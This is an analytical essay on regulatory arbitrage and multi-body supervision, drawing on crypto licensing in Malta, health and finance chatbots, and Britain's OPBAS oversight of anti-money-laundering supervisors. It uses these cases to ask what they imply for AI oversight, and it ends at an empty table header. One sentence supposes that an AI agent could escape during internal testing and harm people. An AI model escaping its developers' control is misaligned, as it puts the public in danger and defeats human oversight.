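In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators, published a review of how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) licensed crypto-asset firms. ESMA thought the MFSA had good resources and engaged with the firms it supervised, but found weaknesses in how it assessed applications, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025).

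*ESMA Reviews Malta's CASP Licensing, Flags Gaps in Crypto Oversight* (Sikder, 2025) reported that the MFSA had licensed at least one firm with unresolved problems. ESMA's reviewers, quoted in Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation allowing cryptocurrency firms*, could not see why the MFSA had not made the firm fix its main deficiencies while it could still withhold the licence.

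The MFSA (2025) emphasised ESMA's overall judgement, which it described as "largely meeting expectations", and pointed out that Malta had regulated crypto firms since 2018 under a similar system. A firm might therefore choose Malta for its experienced officials, or because it was already there, rather than for an easier regulator. ESMA's findings are good evidence that a weak application could succeed in Malta, but they are not evidence that firms went there for that reason or that other countries would have refused them.

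In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian market authorities were worried enough to jointly call for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. The French authority also said it might block firms licensed in other countries. In December the European Commission proposed moving supervision of crypto firms to ESMA, which required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

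### Choosing an AI regulator

An AI company could try to get weaker oversight by changing its regulator, its product's legal classification, or the country where it operates.

In Britain, a company has little choice of AI regulator. There is no AI charter that it could exchange for another regulator's, and each regulator's authority depends on what the company does. A lender that uses a model to assess borrowers can escape the FCA only by giving up lending. Companies may find regulators' overlapping powers a nuisance, but they cannot leave one regulator by signing up with another. This kind of arbitrage is therefore only a prediction for AI in Britain, and it is not very likely to happen.

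Companies have more choice over who checks a product before sale. In the EU, a "notified body", an organisation officially approved to assess devices, examines all but the lowest-risk medical software, and the maker chooses which one. The maker also pays it, so notified bodies have some of the same incentives as the OTS. EU law forbids a maker from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and requires it to disclose earlier refusals. OPBAS wants its database to serve the same purpose for accountants.

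### Wellness tools and financial information

Changing a product's label often costs a company much less than changing its regulator, because it may only have to rewrite its website. As in the example of the woman in Leeds, whether a health chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Three descriptions of a chatbot that answers questions about headaches illustrate this.

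| Maker's description | Likely status in Britain |
|---|---|
| "Keep a diary of your headaches and sleep" | Wellness tool |
| "Learn about common causes of headaches" | General information |
| "Find out whether your headaches are migraines" | Medical device, because it offers a diagnosis |

The same model could power all three, and a user could ask each whether she has migraines. A disclaimer will not protect a maker that advertises a diagnosis, because the MHRA also considers instructions and marketing. But a maker that avoids medical claims can often stay outside the rules, even if it knows many people will ask its product medical questions.

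Whether a maker gains by avoiding medical regulation depends on its customers. Suppose the clinical evidence and outside assessment needed for certification as a medical device would cost £300,000. If only a few private clinics insist on certification and they would bring in £50,000 a year, the maker would need six years to recover the cost and will probably choose the wellness label. If hospitals would spend £400,000 a year on the certified version, the maker has a good reason to accept regulation. Buyers who insist on certification can therefore discourage this kind of arbitrage, but most people who use a free chatbot at home never ask about its legal status.

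In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Whoop, which sells a fitness band, that its feature for estimating blood pressure was an unauthorised medical device. Whoop insisted that it was a wellness feature. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products so that some devices of this kind can avoid medical regulation if they are low-risk and their makers do not present them as a way to diagnose or manage disease. The new guidance made the wellness label more valuable, since more products can now use it.

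OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the same month, letting people connect their medical records and ask about them. OpenAI said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That wording helps keep a product outside medical device law, but it is also a sensible warning to users, and OpenAI's motive is not public. Companies do use labels that bring lighter regulation, but it is harder to show that a particular company chose its label for that purpose and would otherwise have sought approval.

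Financial labels are harder to exploit. Whether a firm has given investment advice depends mainly on what it told the customer, so calling a recommendation "information" does not change its status. This is difficult for firms offering chatbots, because nobody writes each answer in advance. If a chatbot has 200,000 conversations about money in a month and recommends a particular fund in one of every thousand, it makes 200 recommendations, regardless of any disclaimer.

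Since April 2026 the FCA has also allowed "targeted support", which falls between general information and full advice. A firm with the right permission can suggest an investment or pension option to a group of people in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person's finances. For example, a bank's chatbot might tell customers with large cash savings and no debts that people in their position could consider a certain type of fund.

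This gives authorised firms less reason to disguise suggestions as information, because they now have a cheaper way to make them openly. It may do little about general chatbots, whose makers have not applied for permission and may not be carrying on a regulated business. It is reasonable to predict that those companies will engage in arbitrage by labelling suggestions as "information". To document this, the FCA would need to compare a company's description of its chatbot with a large sample of the chatbot's answers.

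### Choosing a country

An AI developer cannot avoid the EU's AI Act by moving abroad unless it gives up European customers, because the Act covers developers anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU. It also cannot choose a member state with a lenient regulator, as a crypto firm can, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU.

Some companies delay products or keep them out of Europe. ChatGPT Health was at first unavailable in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbours). But a company that stays out of a market gives up its revenue there, whereas a crypto firm with a Maltese licence can still sell in France. Withholding a product is therefore closer to avoiding regulation than to arbitrage, and it at least spares local users any risks the product carries.

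The stronger prediction is that, before release, a company could train a model and use it internally in a country with few rules, then prepare only a finished version for stricter markets. If an AI agent escaped during internal testing, people in the stricter countries could still be harmed. Moving this work would be expensive because it requires specialist staff, chips and a lot of electricity. However, most leading developers are already in the United States and China, so they would not have to move to avoid European rules on research.

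A company can also benefit from threatening to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Such a threat is easy to make, and a government that fears losing access to a model may weaken its rules before any company has moved. Reynolds's case against compulsory checks in Britain was based on a similar fear.

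## The overseer of supervisors: Britain's OPBAS

When supervisors treat similar firms differently, a government can keep the supervisors and appoint another body to oversee them. Britain did this in 2018, when it put OPBAS over the 22 professional body supervisors (PBSs). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international AML standards, was about to evaluate Britain. According to RUSI, a defence and security think tank, this forced the government to acknowledge that 22 bodies of such different sizes and abilities might not be fit for the job.

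MPs also worried that professional bodies had to discipline the members they represent. The UK government (2019) noted that the House of Commons Treasury Committee supported OPBAS's role because of this "inherent conflict".

### How OPBAS assesses a supervisor

Suppose a bookkeeper has no written assessment of her money-laundering risks. Her professional body should find out, make her fix it and punish her if the failing is serious. OPBAS checks whether the body has a sensible way of choosing which bookkeepers to inspect, whether its inspectors would notice the missing document, and what they did in earlier cases.

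Its expectations are in a sourcebook, which it revised in January 2023. The sourcebook covers eight areas: governance, the risk-based approach (concentrating on the members most exposed to money laundering), supervision, intelligence sharing, guidance to members, staff training, enforcement and record keeping. OPBAS chooses some bodies for assessment in rotation and others because of warning signs, such as a sharp fall in inspections or a shortage of staff. It reads their policies and a sample of their case files, and gives each area one of four ratings:

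- effective, if the body achieves the intended outcomes consistently
- largely effective, if it achieves them frequently
- partially effective, if it achieves them only occasionally
- ineffective, if there is little or no sign of them.

OPBAS then sends the body a letter listing what it must improve and by when. In its latest round, OPBAS assessed six PBSs between late 2024 and early 2026 and read more than 5,250 pages. At that pace it would need about five years to assess all 22, although it also held more than 90 meetings with PBSs to check on their progress.

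The PBSs pay for OPBAS through fees but cannot choose a different overseer. OPBAS therefore risks less by being strict than the American bank regulators that lose income when a bank changes charter.

If a letter does not work, OPBAS has stronger powers under *The Oversight of Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering and Counter Terrorist Financing Supervision* (2017), a set of Treasury regulations. It can demand information and direct a PBS to take specific steps. Through the FCA, it can also censure a PBS publicly or recommend that the Treasury remove it from the list of AML supervisors. OPBAS had issued directions to four PBSs by 2021, and it issued two more in 2023-24 and one in the latest round. The FCA's first enforcement action against a PBS, a public censure, came only in November 2025.

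### No fines and no rules

OPBAS cannot fine a PBS or make rules for it. Its two enforcement powers are to censure a PBS and to recommend its removal. In HM Treasury's *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervisory Regime Consultation* (2023), the government called these powers a "narrow toolkit" and thought this might partly explain why OPBAS had used them so little.

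OPBAS cannot make rules, and its sourcebook is only guidance. It can censure a PBS for breaching the Money Laundering Regulations, but not simply for falling short of the sourcebook. The Regulations require a PBS to monitor its members "effectively", but a breach of such a general duty is hard to prove unless the failure is glaring. OPBAS told the Treasury that a rule-making power like the FCA's would let it set binding expectations about how well PBSs supervise, beyond the Regulations' requirements.

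One drawback of fines is that members could end up paying for their supervisor's mistakes. If OPBAS could fine a body of 3,000 bookkeepers £300,000, the body might add £100 to each member's fees. The Treasury saw a possible benefit in this, since members might then move to a more effective supervisor, but they might equally move to a cheaper one.

Removal is a severe penalty, but OPBAS would find it hard to use against the bodies that matter most. Lawyers have no default supervisor, so removing the Solicitors Regulation Authority would leave more than 5,000 law firms unsupervised, as everyone involved knows. The procedure was also unclear at first. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury* records that, after MPs asked for a detailed account of how the Treasury would respond to a recommendation of removal, the Treasury promised to publish one.

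The Treasury's consultation suggested some penalties between these extremes. OPBAS might stop a weak PBS from taking on new firms, or order it to give up some of its existing ones. This could work in accountancy, where firms often have a choice of supervisor, but much less well in law. OPBAS might also consider recommending a PBS's removal once it had received two or three directions within a few years.

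Another proposal was to publish more about individual PBSs. OPBAS publishes its ratings without names, so a weak body faces little embarrassment. Some respondents to the consultation thought that naming bodies would push them to improve, while others wanted OPBAS to share its findings only with the body concerned. Publication would also show accountants who want to avoid scrutiny which supervisors are most lenient, a risk that neither group seems to have raised.

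### Compliance and effectiveness since 2018

In 2018 OPBAS visited all 22 PBSs and found that some were barely supervising. *Money laundering and supervising trusted professionals* (Barker, 2019), the FCA director's speech on the results, reported that 23% had no form of supervision and 18% had not even identified whom they needed to supervise. More than 90% had not fully developed a risk-based approach, and only half had issued any fines for AML failings in the previous year. Professional bodies, particularly in accountancy, told OPBAS they believed tough action would make members leave.

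Within a year, the share of PBSs that were not fully applying a risk-based approach fell from 91% to 14%, according to the FCA, and the share without clear accountability for supervision fell from 44% to zero. But 41% of PBSs had taken no enforcement action.

In its 2021 review, OPBAS shifted its focus from whether PBSs had the arrangements that the Regulations require to how well those arrangements worked. According to a comparison by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, 86% of PBSs had adopted a risk-based approach under the old method, but only 19% had an effective one under the new method. The share with adequate arrangements for active supervision fell from 86% to 52%.

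The PBSs had probably not deteriorated that much in a year or two. A body can give every member a written risk rating, as the rules require, then ignore the ratings when choosing whom to inspect. It would have passed the first kind of review and failed the second. The FCA's *OPBAS publishes report on progress and themes from 2020/21* credited PBSs with better technical compliance but still reported "significant weaknesses". Even compliance was incomplete. The Regulations require PBSs to separate supervision from their work on behalf of members, and a third had not done so properly.

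By April 2023 OPBAS had concluded that compliance was much better but effectiveness was still inconsistent, and said this strengthened the case for reforming the system. Of the nine PBSs it assessed in 2023-24, only three had improved overall, all marginally, and most had declined. None was effective in all eight areas. At least six of the 22 PBSs paid outside inspectors or another PBS to do some or all of their inspections, and some of these inspectors were not fully aware of the policies and risk ratings they were supposed to apply.

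The decline may not mean that supervision got much worse. OPBAS had raised its expectations when it revised the sourcebook, so a body could do the same work as before and get a lower rating. It had also deliberately included bodies it was worried about.

According to the FCA's *OPBAS identifies areas where anti-money laundering supervisors can improve*, the results published in March 2026 showed that PBSs were more effective than at any time since 2018, but OPBAS was still concerned that their enforcement was too weak to deter firms from breaking the rules.

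### The latest ratings

The six PBSs in the latest round were each rated in eight areas, for a total of 48 ratings. Four ratings were "effective", 30 "largely effective", 13 "partially effective" and one "ineffective". The table shows how many bodies received one of the top two ratings in each area in the latest round and the previous one.

| Area | 2023-24: effective or largely effective | Latest round: effective or largely effective |
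|---|---|---|
| Governance | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Risk-based approach | 4 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Supervision | 3 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| Intelligence sharing | 4 of 9 | 4 of 6 |
| Guidance to members | 8 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Staff training | 4 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Enforcement | 2 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| Record keeping | 6 of 9 | 4 of 6 |

Supervision and enforcement, the areas that firms are most likely to notice, had the fewest good ratings in both rounds. PBSs did better at governance and giving advice. One body in the latest round was effective at record keeping but only partially effective at governance, supervision and enforcement.

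Overall, the share of ratings in the top two categories rose from 51% to 71%. But OPBAS assessed a different group of bodies each time, and two bodies received all ten of the "ineffective" ratings in 2023-24. Without those two, the 2023-24 share would have been 64% instead of 51%, so much of the apparent improvement could come from which bodies OPBAS assessed.

Outsiders cannot check this because OPBAS anonymises the bodies. The weakest body in both rounds was labelled "PBS6", but OPBAS renumbers them each round, so these may be different organisations. If OPBAS gave each body a permanent code, readers could at least see whether each one was improving.

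### Assisted compliance

OPBAS uses the term "assisted compliance" for a supervisor's habit of helping firms correct their failings when it should be penalising them. Some PBSs supply ready-made templates, which is an extreme form of this.

More often, the supervisor keeps giving the firm more time. One accountancy PBS gave a firm several chances to comply before referring it for enforcement. A legal PBS gave a firm too long to complete its action plan and did too little to check its progress. Most of the PBSs in the latest round set deadlines that were too long or failed to follow up when firms missed them.

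Help is sometimes the right response. If the bookkeeper in Hull has 20 local clients and did not know that she needed a risk assessment, an hour of advice may do more good than a fine. OPBAS accepts advice instead of a fine in some cases but does not want it to be the default.

Lenient enforcement becomes a problem when firms learn to expect it. PBSs reviewed about one in ten of their firms in 2023-24, so a firm can probably ignore the rules for several years before it is reviewed. If it then gets a template and six months to fill it in, it has lost nothing by waiting, and a competitor that did the work at the start has spent time and money for no advantage. OPBAS found that PBSs' many efforts to inform and guide members had not consistently improved compliance.

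Spotlight on Corruption suggested in 2021 that OPBAS might share the habit it criticised in PBSs. OPBAS faulted them for educating their members instead of punishing them, but its own approach consisted mainly of engaging with PBSs. After three years, it had censured no one, even though it had found some PBSs in breach of the Regulations. The comparison is a little unfair, because most PBSs can fine their members and OPBAS cannot fine a PBS. But OPBAS could have used public censure much sooner than it did.

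### The first public censure

The FCA eventually censured the Institute of Certified Bookkeepers, which supervises more than 3,000 bookkeepers. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes how the institute's supervision failed.

The Institute used a software package to decide which members to inspect. Members entered information about their clients, and an algorithm rated each member as low, medium or high risk. By early 2022 many members were not using the software or were not keeping their information up to date, so the compliance team did not trust the ratings. Key staff also did not understand how the algorithm worked. The people who last updated it had left, and nobody at the Institute could find a copy. When staff asked the software company for one, it sent a 2017 version that had been out of use for years.

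The Institute therefore chose whom to inspect mainly by whether they used the software. A bookkeeper with risky clients might avoid an inspection if their data was tidy, while one who served a few local cafés could expect a visit if their profile was empty.

In October 2022 the Institute stopped all inspections. The compliance team expected the pause to last a few weeks, and drew up a list of members to inspect urgently afterwards. The pause lasted nine months, despite the team's repeated complaints. The Institute had no written explanation of the decision. The director responsible told investigators that he or she might have been frustrated in a meeting and said "That's it, we're stopping those", without considering that inspections could continue by video call.

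The Institute later gave several reasons for the suspension. One was that people had complained on social media in March 2022 that its fines were too harsh and were distressing members. The FCA did not accept that this justified the suspension, which began seven months after the complaints. Still, the explanation suggests that a body dependent on its members may find it hard to ignore their anger.

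The FCA found breaches of six requirements, including the duty to monitor members effectively. It could only censure the Institute or recommend its removal, and it chose censure. The Institute had cooperated since the problems came to light and had greatly improved its staff's understanding of the software.

The censure came 28 months after inspections resumed and five weeks after the government announced that PBSs would lose their AML role. It may have warned other bodies not to neglect the role in the meantime, but it came too late to show whether regular public censure would have made PBSs stricter.

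### Four options for reform

The Treasury had consulted on four ways to change the system in the summer of 2023.

| Option | Who would supervise lawyers and accountants for AML | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| OPBAS+ | The same bodies as now, with a stronger OPBAS over the PBSs | Legal and accountancy sectors |
| Consolidation | Two PBSs for the whole UK, or six divided by jurisdiction | Few respondents |
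| Single professional services supervisor | One body, probably public | Financial firms, public bodies and civil society groups |
| Single AML supervisor | One public body, which would also supervise banks, casinos and everyone else | Few respondents |

Consolidation would have kept the best PBSs and removed the rest. Its critics feared the remaining bodies would not understand the varied work of their new firms. They also pointed out that if one of the last two supervisors failed, it would be even harder to find a replacement. A single AML supervisor would have taken work from the FCA and the Gambling Commission. Many respondents saw no reason to think it would do the job better, and doubted that one body could manage so many sectors.

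The serious options were OPBAS+ and a single supervisor for the professions. Nearly everyone who commented on the practicalities of OPBAS+ thought its difficulties were manageable. It would use existing organisations, cost firms the least and probably take the least time. Opponents replied that an easy reform was no use if it left the main problem in place. There would still be 22 PBSs, and some respondents argued that the weak ones would not improve much whatever OPBAS did.

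In October 2025 the UK government decided to make the FCA the single supervisor. It thought that having so many supervisors made some inconsistency inevitable. A single body could compare risks across about 60,000 firms and send its inspectors where they were most needed, while OPBAS could only encourage each PBS to do so among its own members. The government also believed that public supervisors had a stronger enforcement record and that police and other agencies would find it easier to work with a single supervisor.

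New powers for OPBAS would not have solved these problems. Even with the power to fine the Institute of Certified Bookkeepers in 2022, it could not have sent its own inspectors to the Institute's members or moved staff there from a better-resourced PBS. But the government made its choice before publishing an impact assessment, so it had not yet shown that the benefits would exceed the costs. The bill that would allow the transfer reached Parliament in May 2026, according to the Law Society's *Changes to the UK anti-money laundering supervisory regime*. OPBAS's present role will end once the PBSs have handed over their AML work.

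### The professional bodies' case

PBSs and others in their sectors argued that the system was already improving. In 2018 nearly a quarter of PBSs were doing no supervision. OPBAS had since raised standards without structural upheaval, they said, and could raise them further with more powers and more time. They also argued that a professional body knows how its members work, and that separating AML supervision from general conduct supervision would lose useful information. For example, a body investigating a solicitor for mishandling clients' money might come across signs of laundering.

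Some of the evidence supports them. OPBAS thinks the proportion of firms that PBSs inspect compares favourably with the proportion other AML supervisors inspect. Public bodies do not always supervise well either. In 2018 FATF found significant weaknesses in the risk-based approach of every British AML supervisor, including the FCA and HMRC, except the Gambling Commission. According to the Treasury, the FCA and HMRC had both improved by 2022.

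Both the PBSs and OPBAS had an interest in the outcome. AML supervision is an important source of income for some PBSs, and a few respondents warned that losing it could put bodies out of business. OPBAS is part of the FCA, and its criticisms of PBSs helped to make the case for a reform that gave the FCA more work and more power. There is no sign that this interest influenced OPBAS's ratings, and the favourable report of March 2026 suggests that it did not, but it is a reason to want ratings that outsiders can check.

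It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to OPBAS. The current Money Laundering Regulations took effect in June 2017, about six months before OPBAS began work, so PBSs would have had to change some of their practices anyway. OPBAS probably deserves much of the credit for the basic improvements, since it visited every PBS and demanded an action plan. The evidence that it made supervision and enforcement effective is much weaker. After eight years, half of the PBSs in the latest round were still only partially effective in each area.

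### Supervisors who judge their peers

PBSs have no vote on OPBAS's findings, whereas national bank supervisors in the EU had a vote on whether two fellow supervisors had broken the law in the Danske Bank affair.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates these supervisors and can investigate whether one of them has breached EU law. In February 2019, after a request from the European Commission, it opened a formal investigation into the Danish and Estonian authorities. A panel drafted a recommendation that would have found them in breach. But the decision belonged to the EBA's board of supervisors, whose voting members are the heads of the national authorities. In April 2019 the board rejected the draft, and the EBA closed the case.

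The board may have been right on the law. A supervisor can do a poor job without acting illegally, and the EU rules at the time were unclear about how home and host countries should share AML supervision. But the voters each had reasons to be lenient, because they would have to work with the Danes and Estonians for years and a strict precedent might later count against their own authorities. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, reported finding written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members during their deliberations.

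OPBAS's staff do not face this pressure when they rate a PBS. Their findings may still be wrong, but a weak supervisor cannot escape criticism by winning the votes of other weak supervisors.

### Private regulators for AI

Some proposals for AI would give a government a role like that of OPBAS. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the results it wanted, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways to achieve them. A regulator that failed could lose its licence.

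A government might decide, for example, that a model should omit an important warning from no more than one in 100,000 medical summaries. One private regulator might test each update on a large set of old hospital letters, while another might check a sample of live summaries every day, and a developer could hire either. Hadfield and Clark hope that this competition would produce better methods than a government department could, because governments often lack the technical knowledge.

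One advantage over AML supervision is that the government would judge private regulators by results. OPBAS has to judge PBSs largely by their policies, files and decisions, because nobody knows how much money laundering they prevent. But the proposal also makes the PBSs' conflict of interest worse. Accountancy bodies worried that strict enforcement would drive members away, and a private AI regulator would risk losing a much larger customer. If only five developers need its services, losing one might cost it a fifth of its income.

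Measuring results would counteract this only if failures were common enough to count. An error rate in medical summaries is easy to estimate from a large sample, but a serious accident with an AI agent might happen only once in many years. Suppose a careless regulator's clients have a 5% chance of such an accident each year, and a careful regulator's clients have a 1% chance. The probability that each will have a clean record after five years is:

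careless: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

careful: 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

The government would probably see no accidents under either regulator and have no reason to take away a licence. To tell them apart, it would have to examine their methods and case files, as OPBAS does, and it would need the expertise that private regulators were supposed to provide.

California considered a voluntary scheme of this kind. Senate Bill 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would in its original form have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm their products caused. The bill did not become law in 2025. Legislators in other states have introduced similar bills, which usually call the private bodies "independent verification organizations", but no such scheme yet has a record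 to compare with the PBSs'.

Legal protection would give developers a reason to take part, but also to look for the least demanding verifier, because every certificate would bring the same protection. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax verifier, and this threat would be credible if there were many small verifiers. But if one verifier had certified most of the leading models, withdrawing its approval could leave their developers unprotected until they found another. The attorney general might then hesitate, much as the Treasury would hesitate to act against the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

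### Brazil's coordinating authority

Brazil's AI bill would leave sector regulators in charge of AI in their own fields and put the national data protection authority, the ANPD, at the centre of the system. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

Under the Senate's version, the central bank could oversee a lender's use of AI and the health regulator could oversee a medical device. The ANPD would coordinate their work, issue general rules, and act as the default supervisor, regulating AI directly in any sector without its own regulator, such as recruitment.

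The ANPD would mainly coordinate other public authorities and would not rate or discipline them, so it would not be a meta-supervisor in the same sense as OPBAS. If the health regulator neglected AI, the ANPD could raise the matter with the regulator but could not censure it or recommend that it lose its role.

The designs therefore address different weaknesses of OPBAS.

| Weakness of OPBAS | Hadfield and Clark's private regulators | California's bill, as introduced | Brazil's bill, as the Senate passed it |
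|---|---|---|---|
| No power to make rules | Government sets the required results | Attorney general decides which verifiers to approve | ANPD can issue general rules |
| Supervisors depend on the firms they supervise | Worse, because companies choose and pay | Worse, for the same reason | Mostly avoided, because the regulators are public bodies |
| No replacement for some failing supervisors | Solved if there are enough competitors | Solved if there are enough competitors | ANPD covers sectors without a regulator, but does not replace a failing one |
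| No penalty between censure and removal | Depends on the terms of the licence | Withdrawal of approval is the main threat | No penalties for other regulators |

Penalties would be the easiest of these weaknesses to correct in a licensing scheme. A government could write fines, unannounced checks and limits on new customers into every licence from the start. It could also re-test a random sample of the models each verifier had passed, which would give it independent evidence about the verifier's work. OPBAS has to rely largely on the PBSs' own files because it does not supervise the firms itself.

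## Whether the money-laundering record carries over to AI

A critic of Britain's approach to AI could use the AML record of the PBSs as a warning. The argument would have four premises:

1. Divided AML supervision performed poorly.
2. The division was one of the causes.
3. Oversight of AI by sector regulators shares that cause.
4. A less divided system would do better.

If all four premises are true, Britain should bring at least some of its AI oversight together. But the argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, if PBSs are lenient because they depend on their members' fees, their record is a poor guide to how public regulators such as Ofcom would behave, however many there are.

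### How poor the record was

The PBSs have a poor record by OPBAS's standards. OPBAS has found weak supervision and enforcement among them throughout its existence, although its latest ratings are the best it has given.

British AML supervision is ordinary by international standards. FATF rates the effectiveness of each part of a country's AML system as low, moderate, substantial or high, and counts only the top two ratings as effective. In 2018 it rated British supervision, including that of banks, as moderate. In 2022 FATF reviewed its results for 120 countries and found that only 10% supervised effectively.

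FATF has since begun to rate the supervision of non-financial businesses, such as law firms and estate agents, separately from that of banks. According to RUSI's *Unfinished Business*, no country had earned a "high" rating for its non-financial sectors by early September 2026. Most were rated "moderate", with Singapore a notable exception at "substantial".

These ratings measure the quality of supervision, not how much laundering it prevents. OPBAS cites an estimate that criminals may launder more than £100 billion a year through Britain or British companies. If better supervision of accountants stopped £1 billion of that, the total would fall by 1%, far too little to show up in such a rough estimate. The PBSs' supervision clearly fell short of the rules, but nobody knows how much crime that allowed.

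### Why the PBSs were weak

The division of supervision among many bodies best explains why it is inconsistent. Thirteen accountancy bodies, each with its own inspectors and its own view of a fair penalty, will treat similar bookkeepers differently unless someone makes them agree. Supervisors that are not membership bodies can be inconsistent too. Agarwal and colleagues found that American state and federal examiners gave different ratings to the same banks.

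The PBSs' dependence on their members is a better explanation than division for why so many were lenient. Twenty-two separate bodies could all have been strict, and the PBSs' worst ratings tend to be for the work that members like least. The Solicitors Regulation Authority is separate from the body that represents solicitors, and its share of the legal fines issued in 2023-24 was larger than its share of firms. This fits the explanation, though the Authority is also by far the largest legal supervisor, so its size may matter as much as its independence.

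Dependence on members cannot be the whole explanation either. FATF also criticised the FCA and HMRC in 2018, and neither has members to please.

Many PBSs are also very small. According to OPBAS, together they have the equivalent of 213 full-time staff working on AML and spend £15 million a year. An even split would give each of the 22 bodies about ten people and £680,000, and each member of staff would have about 194 firms to watch. Larger PBSs tended to be more effective. Some smaller ones missed their own timetables for reviewing firms, and some relied on one person to handle intelligence. OPBAS also met capable staff whose organisations had not given them the structure or money to do the job well.

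Size does not guarantee good supervision. The Institute of Certified Bookkeepers, one of the larger professional body supervisors, stopped inspecting its members for nine months.

Another reason the PBSs are small is that supervision is divided among 22 of them. Suppose each needs at least three people to write policies, analyse data and deal with the police, however few firms it supervises. Together they would use 66 of their 213 staff for this, leaving 147 to inspect firms and punish breaches. If a single body could do this work with ten people, it would have 203 left, or 38% more, for the same money.

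The remaining explanation is that the job is hard. FATF examined 59 national evaluations in detail and compared supervisors of financial firms with supervisors of everyone else.

| Share of the 59 countries | Financial supervisors | Non-financial supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the risks well or very well | 60% | 24% |
| Largely matched their work to the risks | 17% | 3% |
| Did not match their work to the risks at all | 20% | 46% |

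These countries organise supervision in many different ways, so Britain's arrangements cannot explain why non-financial supervisors do badly nearly everywhere. A bank produces a constant stream of data about its customers' payments, whereas a supervisor of bookkeepers must understand thousands of tiny firms and often learns about them from a form they fill in once a year.

FATF concluded in its guidance that good risk-based supervision depended less on the sector than on the supervisor's resources and tools. Supervisors with more of both narrowed the gap between banks and other businesses but did not close it.

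The second premise therefore holds for some failings but is doubtful for others. Dividing supervision among many bodies made it inconsistent in Britain and probably wasted staff. The supervisors' dependence on their members is a more likely reason for weak penalties than division, and the difficulty of the job limits what any supervisor can achieve.

Moving the PBSs' work to the FCA will not show how much each cause mattered. The new supervisor will be single, public and large, so if results improve, any of these three changes could be the reason. The rejected plan to merge the PBSs into two or six would have been more informative, because it would have reduced their number while leaving them dependent on their members.

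### Australia, Canada and Singapore

Australia has had one main AML supervisor, AUSTRAC, since 2006. It has avoided the inconsistency of Britain's 22 PBSs, but for most of that time it did so by leaving lawyers and accountants unsupervised. Successive governments put off extending the law to them, and their main duties began only in July 2026. FATF rated Australia's supervision as moderate in 2015 and gave Britain, with its 25 supervisors, the same rating three years later.

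Firms that AUSTRAC did supervise also had serious failures. Commonwealth Bank failed to report more than 53,000 large cash transactions on time, mostly deposits at its machines between 2012 and 2015, and paid a penalty of A$700 million in 2018. Westpac paid A$1.3 billion in 2020, after failing to report more than 19 million international transfers on time. A single supervisor obtained very large penalties, but only after the problems had gone on for years.

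Canada's main supervisor, FINTRAC, covers banks, casinos, estate agents and accountants, but not lawyers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that parts of the AML law were unconstitutional when applied to lawyers, partly because they did too little to protect clients' confidential papers from searches. Lawyers therefore answer to their provincial law societies. FATF noted in its latest evaluation that lawyers remain outside the AML law (Bronskill, 2026, *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases*).

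The law societies do provide some supervision. *Report highlights legal regulators' efforts to enhance AMLTF* (So, 2026) reports that they have their own rules on money laundering and that FATF recognised their work to prevent it and to discipline lawyers. The societies wanted the police to share more information with them. Limited information sharing is a common problem when supervisors and investigators work for different organisations.

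Canada offers some of the better evidence for a central supervisor, since FATF rated its supervision as substantial in 2016. But that rating combined banks with other businesses, so good supervision of banks could have offset poor supervision elsewhere. FATF's main criticism in 2026 was that Canada should do more to investigate and prosecute complex laundering, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada should strengthen prosecution of sophisticated financial crime, global watchdog says* (2026). That work falls mostly to police and prosecutors, and the criticism would apply however many supervisors Canada had.

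Singapore, the country with the unusually good rating, does not have a single supervisor. At least seven bodies share the work:

- the Monetary Authority of Singapore, for banks and other financial firms
- the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority, for public accountants and company-formation agents
- the Council for Estate Agencies, for estate agents
- the Controller of Housing, for property developers
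- the Gambling Regulatory Authority, for casinos
- the Ministry of Law, for dealers in precious metals and stones
- the Law Society of Singapore, for lawyers.

FATF still found a gap in Singapore's system, according to Compliance Week's *Singapore's AML framework has a gap against financial crime, FATF finds* (2026). In 2023, Singapore police arrested ten foreigners in a money-laundering case that led to the seizure of more than S$3 billion in assets, including luxury homes and money in several banks. The government responded with heavier penalties for company-formation agents and a system for agencies to share data, but it did not merge the supervisors.

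Singapore's small size and wealth may matter more than how it arranges supervision, and three countries are too few to tell. But its rating does show that dividing supervision by sector doesn't always make it bad. Singapore and Britain also divide the work differently. An estate agent in Singapore has one possible supervisor, whereas a British accountant may have a choice of several that do the same job. Britain's AI regulators are closer to Singapore's arrangement because they mostly don't duplicate each other's work. The FCA covers finance and the MHRA covers medical devices, although the ICO and the EHRC work across every sector.

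Central supervision can also leave out whole professions, a weakness that British critics of the PBSs tend to overlook. Australia left lawyers out for years, Canada still does, and the United States supervises neither lawyers nor accountants for AML, as RUSI points out. Lawyers often resist state supervision because they have to keep their clients' secrets. The UK may have had to let lawyers' own professional bodies supervise them in order to cover them at all.

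### How AI oversight differs

Several differences affect how much the AML record can tell us about AI.

| | AML supervision of the professions | AI oversight in Britain | Effect on the critic's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
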